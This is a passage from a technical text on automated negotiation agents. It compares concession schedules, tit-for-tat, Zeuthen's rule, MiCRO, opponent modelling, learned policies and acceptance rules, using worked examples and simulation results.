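The fixed-fraction agents fail because their schedule is not scaled to the deadline, not because it is geometric. If both agents reach their reservation values by round N, their demands in that round add up to 1 − Z, so a deal is possible whenever a zone of agreement exists. The shape of the schedule only affects how early they reach a deal. A scaled geometric agent takes shrinking steps, so it has conceded more than a linear agent in every round between the first and the last, and a pair of them can never agree later than a linear pair.

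The same reasoning works for the polynomial curves, where two agents with shape parameter β meet at N/(1 + Z)^β, a fixed share of the deadline. Lee and Chang (2008), in *Evaluations of Tactics for Automated Negotiations*, cite a similar result proved by Wang and Chou in 2003, that if both sides base their concessions on elapsed time and negotiate a single issue, the ratio of negotiating time to deadline converges to a constant.

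### How large a fixed fraction would have to be

An owner who wants to keep the fixed-fraction rule can solve its formula for p. Two such agents reach a deal by round N if

**p ≥ 1 − (Z/(1 + Z))^(1/N)**

Rounded up to whole per cents, the smallest fractions are:

| Zone Z | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 22% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 46% | 27% | 15% |

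Z depends on the other side's reservation value, which the agent does not know. As the zone shrinks towards zero, the required fraction rises towards 100 per cent, so no p below that is safe for every zone. An owner can pick a p that is safe down to a small value of Z, such as 0.05, but the agent then gives away too much when the zone is wide. For example, if both reservation values are 25 and the other agent is linear over ten rounds, the linear agent gets about 55 euros when p is 20 per cent, and between 59 and 63 when p is 27 per cent, depending on who moves first.

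Another fix is to keep the fixed fraction and jump to the target in round N. For an agent with a reservation value of 25 and p = 20 per cent, the concession in round 9 is 2.50 euros and the jump in round 10 is about 10 euros. This guarantees a deal when a zone of agreement exists, but anyone who has dealt with the agent before will know to wait for the jump. Scaling the whole schedule spreads that amount over all ten rounds.

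It helps if even one of the two agents scales its schedule. With reservation values of 45, a scaled agent demands 45 euros in round 10 and a 20 per cent fixed-fraction agent demands 50.9, so they reach a deal with 4 euros to spare. With reservation values of 47.5, they demand 47.5 and 53.1 and miss a deal by 64 cents.

All this assumes a shared deadline, but in the model of Faratin and colleagues, each agent has its own time limit and keeps it private. Suppose both agents are linear with reservation values of 45, but one must finish in ten rounds and the other has twenty. The first gives up 5.50 euros a round and the second 2.75, so after ten rounds their demands are 45 and 72.50. The first agent leaves without a deal even though it has conceded all the way to its reservation value. With reservation values of 25, they would agree in round 9, and the agent with twenty rounds would get about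 two thirds of the money. An agent that suspects the other side has a longer deadline gains nothing by conceding faster, since it already reaches its limit in time. It would do better to tell the other side when the talks have to end.

### Closing a share of the gap

"Geometric concession" can also refer to a rule in which the agent, on each turn, closes a fixed share s of the gap between its last offer and the other side's last offer. This rule doesn't depend on the agent's own target. Splitting the difference is the case where s is one half.

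Suppose a seller asks for 100 euros, a buyer offers 0, and they take turns conceding a share s = 20 per cent of the remaining gap. The seller comes down to 80, leaving a gap of 80. The buyer goes up to 16, leaving a gap of 64, and the seller then comes down to 67.20. After m moves the gap is 100 × (1 − s)^m, which is never zero.

The usual rule of accepting any offer at least as good as the agent's own next offer never triggers, because that next offer always lies between the two current positions and is therefore better for the agent than the other side's. Two agents that concede this way will bargain until the deadline, even when their offers differ by a fraction of a cent.

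They need a tolerance, a gap small enough that either agent simply accepts. The number of moves it takes to get from gap G to tolerance e is ln(G/e) / −ln(1 − s), rounded up:

| Share closed per move | Moves to a gap of 1 euro | Moves to a gap of 5 euros | Price they approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 29 | 47.40 |
| 20% | 21 | 14 | 44.40 |
| 30% | 13 | 9 | 41.20 |
| 50% | 7 | 5 | 33.30 |

These are single moves, and each round has two, so ten rounds allow 20 moves. If agents close 20 per cent of the remaining gap with each move, a gap of 100 euros shrinks to 1.15 euros after ten rounds, one move short of a 1-euro tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 euros, they reach a deal in round 7. To get from 100 euros to 1 within ten rounds, they must close at least 20.6 per cent per move.

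A minimum price step can replace a tolerance, but only if the agents round their concessions up. If they negotiate in whole euros, the gap then goes 100, 80, 64, 51, 40 and so on, and closes on the 17th move, in round 9. If they round to the nearest euro instead, the gap shrinks to 2 euros by the 17th move and stays there, because 20 per cent of 2 euros rounds to zero.

The last column of the table shows a bias against whoever moves first. The first mover closes a share s of the full gap and the second closes the same share of what is left, so the first mover makes 1/(2 − s) of the total concession. When both split the difference (s = 1/2), that is two thirds.

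The rule also ignores the agent's limit. A seller with a reservation value of 50 has to stop there, and after that only the buyer's moves close the gap. An agent that follows this rule against an opponent who doesn't move will give up nearly everything. After ten moves of 20 per cent, the seller's price is 10.70.

### What an early agreement costs

Scaled geometric agents, whose steps shrink, agree soonest in the table of meeting rounds, but an agent that concedes faster than the other side gets a worse deal. With N = 10 and both reservation values at 25, a linear agent meets a 20 per cent fixed-fraction agent in round 6, when the linear agent is demanding 55 and the other 44.66. The linear agent therefore gets about 55 and the fixed-fraction agent about 45.

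Geometric steps can also grow. A scaled schedule with a ratio of 1.25 takes the same steps as the ratio-0.8 schedule in reverse order, which makes it a Boulware schedule. Two agents with this schedule meet in round 9 when the zone is 0.5, and in round 10 for the three narrower zones. They still reach a deal whenever one exists, but usually on the last exchange.

The table below gives the row agent's share of the 100 euros and the round of agreement when both reservation values are 25. The shares are averaged over which agent moves first.

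| | Against shrinking steps (0.8) | Against linear | Against growing steps (1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shrinking steps** | 50, round 5 | 41, round 6 | 34, round 7 |
| **Linear** | 59, round 6 | 50, round 7 | 42, round 8 |
| **Growing steps** | 66, round 7 | 58, round 8 | 50, round 9 |

Growing steps do best in every column, so each agent should hold out if delay does not reduce its payoff. Two agents that both hold out split the money equally, as do two agents that concede quickly, but they agree four rounds later.

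Delay often does cost something. Suppose everything, including each side's alternative, loses 5 per cent of its value in each round. The row agent's shares are then worth:

| | Against shrinking steps | Against linear | Against growing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shrinking steps** | 38.7 | 30.0 | 23.6 |
| **Linear** | 43.6 | 34.9 | 28.1 |
| **Growing steps** | 46.2 | 38.2 | 31.5 |

Growing steps are still the best reply to every schedule, but two agents that both use them get 31.5 each, while two that concede quickly would get 38.7 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by holding out whatever the other does, but both lose when both hold out. Only a very high cost of delay changes the incentive. At 20 per cent a round, growing steps do worst of the three schedules against every opponent, and shrinking steps do best or tie for best. At around 15 per cent, the linear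 schedule does about as well as either.

If an agent negotiates with the same partner every week, its owner could agree with that partner on a common concession schedule, since most of the loss comes from each side guarding against the other.

These calculations are for a single issue. When there are several issues, conceding quickly has another drawback, because the parties settle before they find the trades that would benefit both, as Somefun and colleagues saw in their simulations.

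### Simulations with long deadlines

Lee and Chang ran the comparison on a large scale. They built 26,244 two-issue negotiations by combining weights from 0.1 to 0.9 with six shapes of evaluation function, and played each one with every pairing of six tactics, 944,784 negotiations in all. The limit was 200 rounds. Three of the tactics were polynomial schedules that follow the clock: Boulware with β = 0.2, linear, and Conceder with β = 2. The table gives the average utility of the agent in the row, which moved first, and the average round of agreement:

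| | Against Conceder | Against linear | Against Boulware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conceder** | 0.61, round 33 | 0.50, round 56 | 0.24, round 128 |
| **Linear** | 0.72, round 56 | 0.62, round 78 | 0.34, round 139 |
| **Boulware** | 0.89, round 127 | 0.83, round 139 | 0.61, round 166 |

The pattern is the same as in the division of 100 euros but stronger, because the curves are further apart. The agent that concedes more slowly gets the better deal in every unequal pairing, and agents that concede at the same pace end with nearly equal shares, whatever that pace is. At two messages a round, two Conceders need about 66 messages to reach the result that two Boulware agents reach in 332.

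Unequal pairings also lower the agents' total utility. Two agents with the same schedule get about 1.23 between them, while a Conceder and a Boulware agent get 1.13. Lee and Chang measured how far each deal was from the point on the Pareto frontier where both sides have the same utility. The average distance was 0.12 to 0.13 for equal pairings and about 0.48 when a Conceder met a Boulware agent.

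The simulated round counts are close to the theoretical ones. Two linear agents that start at 1.0 and aim for 0 over 200 rounds should both reach 0.62 in round 76, and the simulation gave 78. For Boulware agents, the same calculation gives about 165, and the simulation gave 166.

Pairs of clock-driven agents reached a deal in all 26,244 cases, so these results can't show which schedule is safest. Both sides were willing to go down to a utility of 0, which made the zone of agreement as wide as possible, and 200 rounds left plenty of time. A fair test of safety needs narrow zones and few rounds.

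Lee and Chang add that if the limit were cut from 200 rounds to 130, few Boulware negotiations would end in a deal. That is true of agents that still concede as if they had 200 rounds. A Boulware agent that uses the new limit reaches the same point on its curve at round 108, 83 per cent of the way through. The 200-round schedule has the same flaw as the fixed fraction, since neither takes account of the actual deadline.

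### Simulations with ten rounds

The freight simulations of Nguyen and colleagues had a much tighter limit of ten rounds. They included three fixed schedules, each with 21,000 negotiations against the scripted carriers, and the broker's target moved up or down by 5 to 40 per cent at some point between rounds 2 and 7. Savings are the part of the price range that the broker kept, counted only when there was a deal:

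| Broker's schedule | Deals | Savings | Rounds to a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (β = 0.6) | 66.0% | 0.722 | 7.5 |
| Linear | 68.4% | 0.691 | 6.9 |
| Conceder (β = 2) | 72.3% | 0.636 | 6.4 |

Here the shape of the schedule does change the number of deals, which seems to contradict the calculations above. The results differ because the broker stops at a target in the middle of the price range, which puts half of the bargaining zone out of its reach from the start, and because some carriers leave before round 10.

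The Hardliner carrier, for instance, walks away in round 8 unless the broker has come at least 60 per cent of the way up the range. The broker's target is 50 per cent of the way up, so no concession schedule can satisfy this carrier unless the pricing model raises the target. A linear broker has made 80 per cent of its planned concession by round 8, so its target would have to rise to 75 per cent of the range. A Conceder's target would have to rise to 67 per cent and a Boulware broker's to 87 per cent. In the simulations, the Boulware and linear brokers never reached a deal with a Hardliner, and the Conceder reached one in 10.8 per cent of cases. With carriers that drop their price once and then barely move, the Conceder reached a deal 50.8 per cent of the time and the Boulware broker 29.9 per cent.

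The best schedule depends on how much a missed deal costs. Multiplying the deal rate by the savings gives 0.477 for Boulware, 0.473 for linear and 0.460 for the Conceder. This is the average saving if a load without a truck costs the broker no more than paying its maximum rate would have. If a missed load costs more than that, the averages in the table put linear ahead of Boulware once the extra cost is about a sixth of the price range, and the Conceder ahead of linear at about a third. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the three results are close, but it is plausible that the agent should concede earlier when a failure costs more.

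Conceding early also makes retracted offers more common when the target moves. Retracted offers averaged 0.26 per negotiation with the Conceder, 0.17 with the linear schedule and 0.07 with Boulware.

The paper's own formula for β, which comes with the rule against retractions, led to a deal in 65.1 per cent of negotiations, fewer than any of the three fixed schedules. Its average savings were 0.690, level with the linear schedule. On narrow ranges, its deal rate was 68.4 per cent and its savings were 0.617, both lower than the fixed Conceder's, since the fixed schedules' results hardly changed with the width of the range. On wide ranges, the formula's savings rose to 0.764, but its deal rate fell to 60.6 per cent. The reason to use it is therefore to avoid retractions.

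Changing the formula's one constant moves it along the same trade-off between deal rate and savings. In another 126,000 negotiations across six settings, the toughest produced deals in 57.5 per cent of cases, with savings of 0.775, and the softest in 67.3 per cent, with savings of 0.642.

### Shrinking concessions and human opponents

These scripted opponents at most copy the size of a concession, while people draw conclusions from it. Lee and Chang suspected that a Boulware agent would enrage its opponent, because it makes no obvious concession until the end even if the other side has given up a lot. Their simulations could not test this. Experiments with people have tested the opposite pattern, in which each concession is smaller than the last.

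In *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations* (2021), Tey, Schaerer and colleagues report seven studies with 2,311 participants on bargaining over a fixed amount. People who received shrinking concessions made less ambitious counter-offers and, in the study that measured final deals, got worse deals. The shrinking concessions led them to expect little more from the other side, so they overestimated its reservation price. In the group's survey of experienced negotiators, only 6 per cent used this pattern unprompted, and the usual habit was to concede the same amount each time.

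The group's article for managers, *What's the Best Way to Give Ground in a Negotiation?* (2021), describes three of the experiments. In one, MBA students negotiated the rent of a flat advertised at 1,500 dollars with a program that played the landlord. The program came down in equal steps to 1,400, 1,300 and 1,200 for half of the students, and in shrinking steps to 1,300, 1,225 and 1,200 for the other half. Both versions end at the same price after the same number of rounds, so the experiment compares two schedules scaled to the deadline, one linear and one close to geometric. (A scaled geometric schedule with a ratio of 0.36 would match the second to within 3 dollars.) The students who saw shrinking steps made higher last offers, averaging 879 dollars against 811. The article prints these two numbers in the wrong order, but its text is clear about which group offered more.

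If a landlord comes down to 1,200 dollars in steps of 200, 75 and 25, the next step might be 9 or 10, and all the remaining steps together would come to about 14, so the landlord's limit seems to be just under 1,200. If the three steps were 100 each, the obvious guess is that the next offer will be 1,100.

In the second experiment, executive MBA students negotiated a signing bonus by email. Every recruiter opened at 20,000 dollars. Some raised the offer by 2,000, then 750, then 250, and others went straight to 23,000. The candidates' final counter-offers averaged 23,650 dollars after the three shrinking concessions and 28,161 after the single one. This is the largest effect in the article, but the two groups also differed in the number of concessions, so the shrinking size of the concessions may not explain all of it.

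The third experiment is the most useful for setting a ratio. Buyers negotiated with a simulated seller over a second-hand laptop priced at 1,500 dollars, and the seller made three concessions in one of four patterns:

| Seller's concessions | Buyers' average highest offer |
|---|---|
| Equal | $909 |
| Shrinking slowly | $957 |
| Shrinking at a moderate pace | $975 |
| One very large, then very small ones | $937 |

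The best pattern of shrinking steps earned the seller 66 dollars more than equal steps, a gain of about 7 per cent. Buyers may not notice the pattern if the steps shrink too slowly, but if they shrink too fast, the opening price looks like a fluke and the later concessions look like a trick. The paper also found a smaller effect when there were too few or too many rounds, and when recipients of the offers focused on their target price.

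When an agent bargains with people, the scaled geometric schedule with shrinking steps has an advantage that would not appear in any simulation against clock-driven programs. This advantage may not make up for the larger concessions the agent makes early. The experiments compared offers after a fixed number of concessions, so they do not show how the pattern performs against an experienced buyer who waits for the deadline. Tey and colleagues advise against the pattern when market prices make limits easy to estimate, or when the parties could gain more by trading across several issues.

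They also found that buyers offered still more if the seller said it was reaching its limit, and they note that the signal works whether or not the limit is real. An owner who does not want an agent to bluff can end the schedule at the true reservation value, so that the shrinking steps point to a real limit.

A program on the other side can make the same inference exactly. Suppose an agent uses the fixed-fraction rule and its first three demands are 100, 85 and 73. The steps are 15 and 12, a ratio of 0.8, so the remaining steps add up to 12 × 0.8/0.2 = 48, and the agent's target must be 73 − 48 = 25. If the agent instead uses the scaled schedule with the same target and ten rounds, its first three demands are 100, 83.20 and 69.75, and the same calculation gives a target of 16. The opponent would then expect the agent to concede 9 euros more than it ever will, and could hold out for a deal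 the agent won't accept.

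## Responding to the other side's offers

An agent that follows a fixed time schedule concedes as much to a stubborn opponent as to a generous one. It can instead base its concessions on the offers it receives, but it can evaluate those offers only with its own utility function, and reacting to them may not produce an agreement by the deadline.

### Tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat agent cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. In *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker describe one that reached the finals of the 2011 ANAC competition.

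Faratin and colleagues had three versions in their 1998 model. Suppose the printer's buyer has offered 60, 63 and 75 euros, and the seller's last price was 100:

| Version | What the seller copies | Seller's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The buyer's last step of 12 euros | 88.00 |
| Relative | The ratio of the buyer's last two offers, 63/75 = 0.84 | 84.00 |
| Averaged | The average of the last two such ratios, 0.95 and 0.84 | 89.60 |

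The relative version concedes 16 euros in return for 12, because it matches the buyer's concession as a percentage and the seller's price is higher than the buyer's. The averaged version reacts less to a single jump in the other side's offers. In all three versions, the agent stops conceding at its reservation value.

Tit-for-tat does well against an opponent that concedes late. Suppose two agents divide 100 euros over six offers each, and one of them has a reservation value of 25 and doubles its concession every time. It demands 100, 97.58, 92.74, 83.06 and 63.71, and would end at 25. An agent that copies each concession is always one step behind, so it is still demanding 63.71 when its opponent makes the last and largest concession, and it gets about 64 euros.

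Two tit-for-tat agents do worse, because neither moves until the other concedes. If the first concession is 5 euros, both keep conceding 5 euros a round and agree on 50 each in round 10. With a deadline of six rounds, each is still demanding 70 when time runs out, and both get nothing. To finish in N rounds, the first concession has to be at least 50/N euros, so at least one agent still has to take the deadline into account.

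Pure copying also fails when the bargaining zone is lopsided. If the reservation values are 55 and 25, any split that gives the first agent between 55 and 75 euros is better than no deal for both. But the first agent stops after conceding 45 euros, the second copies it and also stops at 55, and their demands add up to 110. The agents could avoid this by copying each other's progress towards a particular deal, such as Nash's solution, which gives the first agent 65 euros and the second 35. When the first has moved halfway from 100 to 65, the second moves halfway from 100 to 35, so they reach the deal together. To do this, each agent needs an estimate of the other's reservation value.

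### Whose weights measure the concession

With several issues, a tit-for-tat agent has to decide how large the other side's concession was. The obvious measure is the change in its own utility, but this is a poor guide to what the other side gave up. Suppose the dealer has opened with 7,200 euros, five weeks and no warranty, and now improves one issue by one option:

| Dealer's move | Change in the school's utility | Change in the dealer's utility |
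|---|---|---|
| Price to 6,600 euros | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| Delivery to 3 weeks | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Warranty to 12 months | +0.10 | −0.25 |

A school that matches the dealer's moves by the change in its own utility concedes most in response to the move that reduced the dealer's utility least. This has some benefit, because price is the issue on which the dealer ought to concede. But the school would be wrong to conclude from the first move that the dealer is soft, or from the third that it is stubborn.

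The measure can even get the direction wrong. If the dealer moves from 6,600 euros, five weeks and no warranty to 7,200 euros, five weeks and a 12-month warranty, its own utility falls from 0.90 to 0.75, but the school's utility also falls, from 0.25 to 0.10. If the school's agent played literal tit-for-tat, it would respond to this concession by raising its demand by 0.15. If the dealer's agent worked the same way, their positions would move further apart.

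An agent should never treat an apparent retreat by the other side as a reason to retreat itself. It should compare the best offer it has received so far with the other side's opening offer, instead of comparing the last two offers. If it has an estimate of the other side's weights, it can also calculate how much utility the other side gave up with each move, and reserve its own large concessions for moves that involved large sacrifices.

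### Zeuthen's rule for who concedes

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the party with more to lose from a breakdown should give way. Researchers pair his rule with the monotonic concession protocol, in which both agents propose a deal at the same time in each round instead of alternating offers. If either agent values the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they have a deal. Otherwise each agent either repeats its proposal or concedes by proposing something better for the other side. No agent may take a concession back, and if both repeat their proposals in the same round, the negotiation fails.

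Zeuthen's rule measures each agent's willingness to risk failure:

risk = (gain from its own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from its own proposal

An agent's risk is what it loses by accepting the other side's offer, divided by what it loses if the talks fail. Gains are measured relative to no deal. The agent with the lower risk concedes just enough to make its risk the higher of the two.

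For the school, no deal is worth 0.35 because of the other dealer's quote. Suppose the dealer has no other buyer, so no deal is worth 0 to it. Each side starts with the Pareto-optimal offer that it likes best among those that beat no deal for both. Each proposal below shows the school's utility first and then the dealer's:

| Round | School proposes | Dealer proposes | School's risk | Dealer's risk | Who concedes |
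|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.69 | Dealer |
| 2 | 0.90 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.62 | School |
| 3 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.23 | Dealer |
| 4 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.50 | | | Deal |

In round 1, for example, the school would gain 0.55 from its own proposal and 0.15 from the dealer's, so its risk is 0.40/0.55 = 0.73.

The agents reach the deal that maximises the product of their gains, which is Nash's solution. Here that product is 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, and the next best is 0.195. Agent A's risk is 1 minus the ratio of its gain from B's proposal to its gain from its own, and B's risk is defined likewise. If A's risk is lower than B's, multiplying through by the denominators shows that the product of gains is smaller at A's proposal than at B's. So the agent whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes, and the proposals move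 to larger products until they reach the largest.

To compare risks, each agent needs to know the other's utilities and the other's value of no deal. Suppose the dealer doesn't know about the school's other quote and assumes that no deal is worth 0 to the school. It then calculates the school's risk in round 1 as 0.40/0.90 = 0.44, below its own 0.69, and waits for the school to concede. The school, which has the right numbers, waits for the dealer to concede. Neither does, so the negotiation fails in its first round, although four Pareto-optimal deals would have been better than no deal for both.

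### MiCRO

Dave de Jonge's strategy MiCRO, which stands for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers, needs no information about the other side at all. It counts the other side's offers and ignores what they are worth:

1. Before the negotiation, sort all possible offers by the agent's own utility, best first, and drop those below the reservation value.
2. On each turn, count the different offers the agent has made so far and the different offers it has received.
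3. If the other side has made at least as many different offers as the agent has, get the next offer on the list ready. Otherwise, pick one of the earlier offers at random to repeat.
4. Accept the offer on the table if it is at least as good for the agent as the worst offer it has made or is about to make. If not, send the offer from step 3.

The agent makes one new offer for each new offer it receives, and if the opponent only repeats earlier offers, the agent repeats its own. Counting new offers avoids the problem tit-for-tat has with measuring concessions, because any new offer counts as a concession, whatever its effect on the agent's own utility.

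If the school and the dealer both use MiCRO, they work down their lists of 27 offers at the same pace. The dealer's first seven offers are worth at most 0.50 to the school, while the school's own seventh-best offer is worth 0.70, so the school rejects them. In round 8 both reach 6,000 euros, three weeks and no warranty, which is worth 0.65 to each, and they agree on it. Each has another offer worth 0.65 to itself, so an unlucky tie-break can delay the deal to round 9. The deal is on the Pareto frontier, although neither agent knew the other's weights.

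De Jonge proved that MiCRO is game-theoretically optimal for certain types of negotiation, given mild assumptions about the opponent. The laptop case shows why some such assumptions are necessary. Suppose the dealer uses MiCRO and the school must make its offers in order of its own preference, without skipping any. The school cannot do better than 0.65. If it stops making new offers, so does the dealer. If it continues, the dealer rejects its first seven offers, and the first one the dealer will accept is worth 0.65 to each side. The same holds with the roles reversed, so neither side gains by departing from MiCRO.

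Without the restriction on order, the school can exploit a MiCRO dealer. Eleven of the 27 offers are worth 0.40 or less to the dealer. The school can send all eleven, including some it doesn't want itself, because the dealer will reject each one and answer with a new offer of its own. By round 12 the dealer has worked so far down its list that it accepts 6,000 euros, one week and no warranty, worth 0.80 to the school and 0.50 to the dealer. The trick needs plenty of rounds. It is also harder in practice than in theory, because to do it safely the school would have to know the dealer's preferences fairly well and know that the dealer was using MiCRO.

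MiCRO's more serious weakness is that it ignores the deadline. An agent that makes one new offer per round gets no further than its Nth-best offer in N rounds. With a limit of six rounds, the school and the dealer both stop at offers worth 0.75 to themselves and reach no deal. Two agents with linear schedules from 1.00 to 0.40 would reach the 0.65 deal in round 4 if they estimated each other's weights well enough to pick it. The problem grows with the number of possible offers. In the negotiation with ten equally weighted issues and ten options each, an agent's thousandth-best offer is still worth 0.96 to it.

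If there are few rounds, the owner can have the agent drop several places on its list for each new offer it receives. Dropping two places at a time would take the school to 0.65 in round 5. But dropping several places at a time makes MiCRO easier to exploit, because an opponent that drops one place at a time gains more from the exchange. In experiments, MiCRO beat the top ANAC agents from several years, and researchers have since extended it to more than two parties.

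### Forecasting the other side's concessions

An agent can also try to predict the other side's future offers and set its own target accordingly. Competition agents often do this with Gaussian-process regression, which fits a smooth curve to past data and gives a prediction for each future time, with a range of uncertainty that widens the further ahead it predicts. The agent records the best offer it has received in each period, measured by its own utility, and forecasts the best offer for each remaining period.

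It then chooses a time and a demand. Suppose round 5 of 10 has just ended, and the school can still fall back on its quote worth 0.35. If it insists on a utility of u in some later round, its expected utility is u × P + 0.35 × (1 − P), where P is the forecast probability of an offer worth at least u. With normally distributed errors, the calculation might look like this:

| Round | Forecast (mean ± standard deviation) | Best demand | Expected utility | If everything loses 5% a round |
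|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.437 | 0.415 |
| 8 | 0.62 ± 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.512 | 0.439 |
| 10 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.563 | 0.435 |

If delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal, the school should wait until round 10 and aim for a utility of 0.62. If each round of delay reduces the value by 5 per cent, it should aim for 0.56 in round 8. The agent draws a concession curve to that point and repeats the whole calculation when the next offer arrives.

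The forecast is unreliable against a Boulware opponent, which barely moves for most of the negotiation, so a curve fitted to its early offers predicts that it will concede little. In the six-round schedule with doubling steps from 1.00 to 0.40, the opponent is at 0.94 in round 3 and 0.86 in round 4. An agent that extends that step in a straight line expects the opponent to end at 0.70 instead of 0.40. The agent may well concede to meet an opponent that was about to make most of its concessions anyway.

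Recognising the type of opponent may be easier than predicting its exact offers. *Predicting Concession Curves of Negotiating Agents* uses machine-learning models to classify opponents as Boulware, linear, Conceder or strategic from their sequences of offers. Adding features for the concession in each quarter and the variance of the offers gave statistically significant improvements in 7 of 12 combinations of model and scenario. The gains were largest for strategic agents, which adapt their behaviour as they go.

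### Learning from the previous meeting

*ChargingBoul* describes an agent that studies how an opponent behaved in one session and changes its settings for the next, rather than forecasting within a session. In the 2022 ANAC competition, where each pair of agents met 50 times, the agent came second with an average utility of 0.724, which was 0.001 behind the winner.

After each session, ChargingBoul computes two indices from the offers it received. For the first, it splits the sequence in half and counts the distinct offers in each half. If the second half has more, it adds 1 to the index and repeats the test on that half. An index of 5 means that even in the last sixteenth of the session, the second half had more variety than the first, so the opponent was holding back until the end. The second index works the same way but compares the offers' average utility for ChargingBoul.

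An opponent with a first index of at least 5 counts as Boulware. Otherwise, a second index of 2 or less makes it a Hardliner and a higher one a Conceder. The agent then adjusts its polynomial schedule, which by default runs from 1.0 to 0.5 with β = 0.1:

- Against a Boulware opponent it sets β to 0.2 when the first index is 5 and halves it for each further point, so that it concedes about as late as the opponent did.
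- Against a Conceder it lowers the target from 0.5 to 0.4, to make a deal more certain.
- Against a Hardliner it changes nothing.

Near the deadline, the agent makes one more adjustment against Boulware opponents only, lowering its target from 0.5 to 0.3. With an index of 5, it does this in the last 1/32 of the session. It then sends back the best offer it has received if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent, so a stubborn opponent can still get a deal but not a very lopsided one.

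Refusing to concede to Hardliners makes sense in a tournament, where an agent that never concedes needs deals with softer agents to score well and loses more from a failed negotiation than ChargingBoul does. A company buying laptops gets no benefit from its supplier's bad results elsewhere, so its agent should consider only what the company itself loses if the deal fails. The method also depends on repeat meetings, because at a first meeting the agent has only its default settings.

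### Policies learned by trial and error

All these rules contain numbers and thresholds that a designer chose. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead plays many negotiations and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. It learns a policy, a function from what it has observed to its next move. Earlier work often applied learning to one part of the negotiation. For example, one agent learned how much utility to ask for, while conventional code chose the offer and decided when to accept.

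Renting and colleagues trained a policy that, on each turn, either accepts the other side's offer or makes a counter-offer by picking an option for every issue, so there is no explicit aspiration level or concession schedule. The reward is the utility of the deal, or 0 if there is none after 40 rounds. The input is a graph with a node for each issue and each option, because a network that takes a fixed number of inputs would work only for negotiations of one size. Each option's node holds five numbers: its score for the agent, whether each side named it in its last offer, and how often each side has named it so far. Another node holds the number of issues and the time elapsed.

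The policy trained for two million steps against three opponents that followed Boulware, linear and Conceder schedules and a fourth that made random offers. It did well against all four on problems it had never seen. Its results were much lower when training and testing also included the 2022 ANAC agents. One of those agents, ChargingBoul, got an average utility of about 0.96 against the policy.

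Part of the reason may be that the policy's input includes how often the opponent has named each option but not in what order, so the policy cannot distinguish an opponent that conceded early and then stopped from one that has just begun to concede. Renting and colleagues considered a network with memory of every offer but left it for future work because it requires more computation. Waiting also helps against the clock-driven opponents, but it may help little against agents that adapt.

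### When to accept

However an agent sets its concessions, there is no deal unless one side accepts an offer. In the 2010 ANAC competition, an agent called Agent Smith finished last of seven because of a mistake in its acceptance rule.

*Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) compared 102 acceptance rules. It tested each rule by substituting it for the acceptance rules of three top competition agents while keeping their bidding strategies. Each rule was tested in 2,520 three-minute negotiations, against seven opponents in four scenarios with 27 to 1,600 possible offers. The opponents could not accept offers, so each deal depended on the rule under test. A failed negotiation scored 0.

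| Accept if the offer is | Deals | Utility per deal | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth at least 0.20 | 100% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Worth at least 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| Worth at least 0.80 | 60% | 0.842 | 0.501 |
| Worth at least 0.90 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| At least as good as the agent's last offer | 80% | 0.851 | 0.680 |
| At least as good as its next offer | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
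| Nearly as good as its next offer | 89% | 0.830 | 0.737 |
| Anything at all, after 95% of the time | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| As good as its next offer or, after 98% of the time, better than recent offers | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| As good as its next offer or, after 99% of the time, better than all earlier offers | 93% | 0.796 | 0.737 |

The overall utility is the share of negotiations that end in a deal times the average utility of those deals, and most acceptance rules improve one at the expense of the other. A fixed threshold is the crudest of these rules. A threshold of 0.55 was best on average, but the best value varied widely between scenarios. It was about 0.6 when a bicycle maker and a parts supplier had strongly opposed interests, and 0.7 to 0.8 when two people with different tastes shopped for groceries together. An owner rarely knows in advance which kind of negotiation to expect.

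The next-offer rule, which Faratin and colleagues also used, missed almost a fifth of the deals. It accepts only when the agent's own bidding has come down far enough, and several of these bidding strategies did not concede enough near the end. Allowing a small gap between the two offers helped a lot. The version in the table multiplies the utility of the other side's offer by 1.02, adds 0.04, and compares the result with the utility of the agent's next offer.

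The best rules also depended on the time remaining. Shortly before the deadline, the agent looks back over a period as long as the time left, and accepts the current offer if it beats everything the other side sent in that period. With 2 per cent of the time remaining, it looks at the previous 2 per cent. The reasoning is that the other side is unlikely to make a much better offer in the remaining time than it did in the same amount of time just before. This rule scored 0.762, against 0.737 for the agents' original acceptance rules. Holding out for the best offer of the whole negotiation was too ambitious, because the other side had often made that offer early and did not repeat it.

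These agents exchanged offers in real time and could not tell which offer would be the last. In a negotiation with a fixed number of rounds, an agent knows when the last offer is coming, so it can handle the end more easily and has less excuse for mistakes there.

### How an acceptance rule loses a deal

Two linear agents divide 100 euros over ten rounds, both with reservation values of 47.50. Each gives up 5.25 euros a round, so a deal is possible in round 10 and not before. In round 9 the agent that moves first demands 52.75, leaving 47.25 for the other. In round 10 it demands 47.50, leaving 52.50. The result depends on the second agent's acceptance rule:

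| Second agent accepts | What happens | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at least as good as its next offer (47.50) | Accepts in round 10 | 52.50 |
| Anything at least as good as its last offer (52.75) | Refuses 52.50 | No deal |
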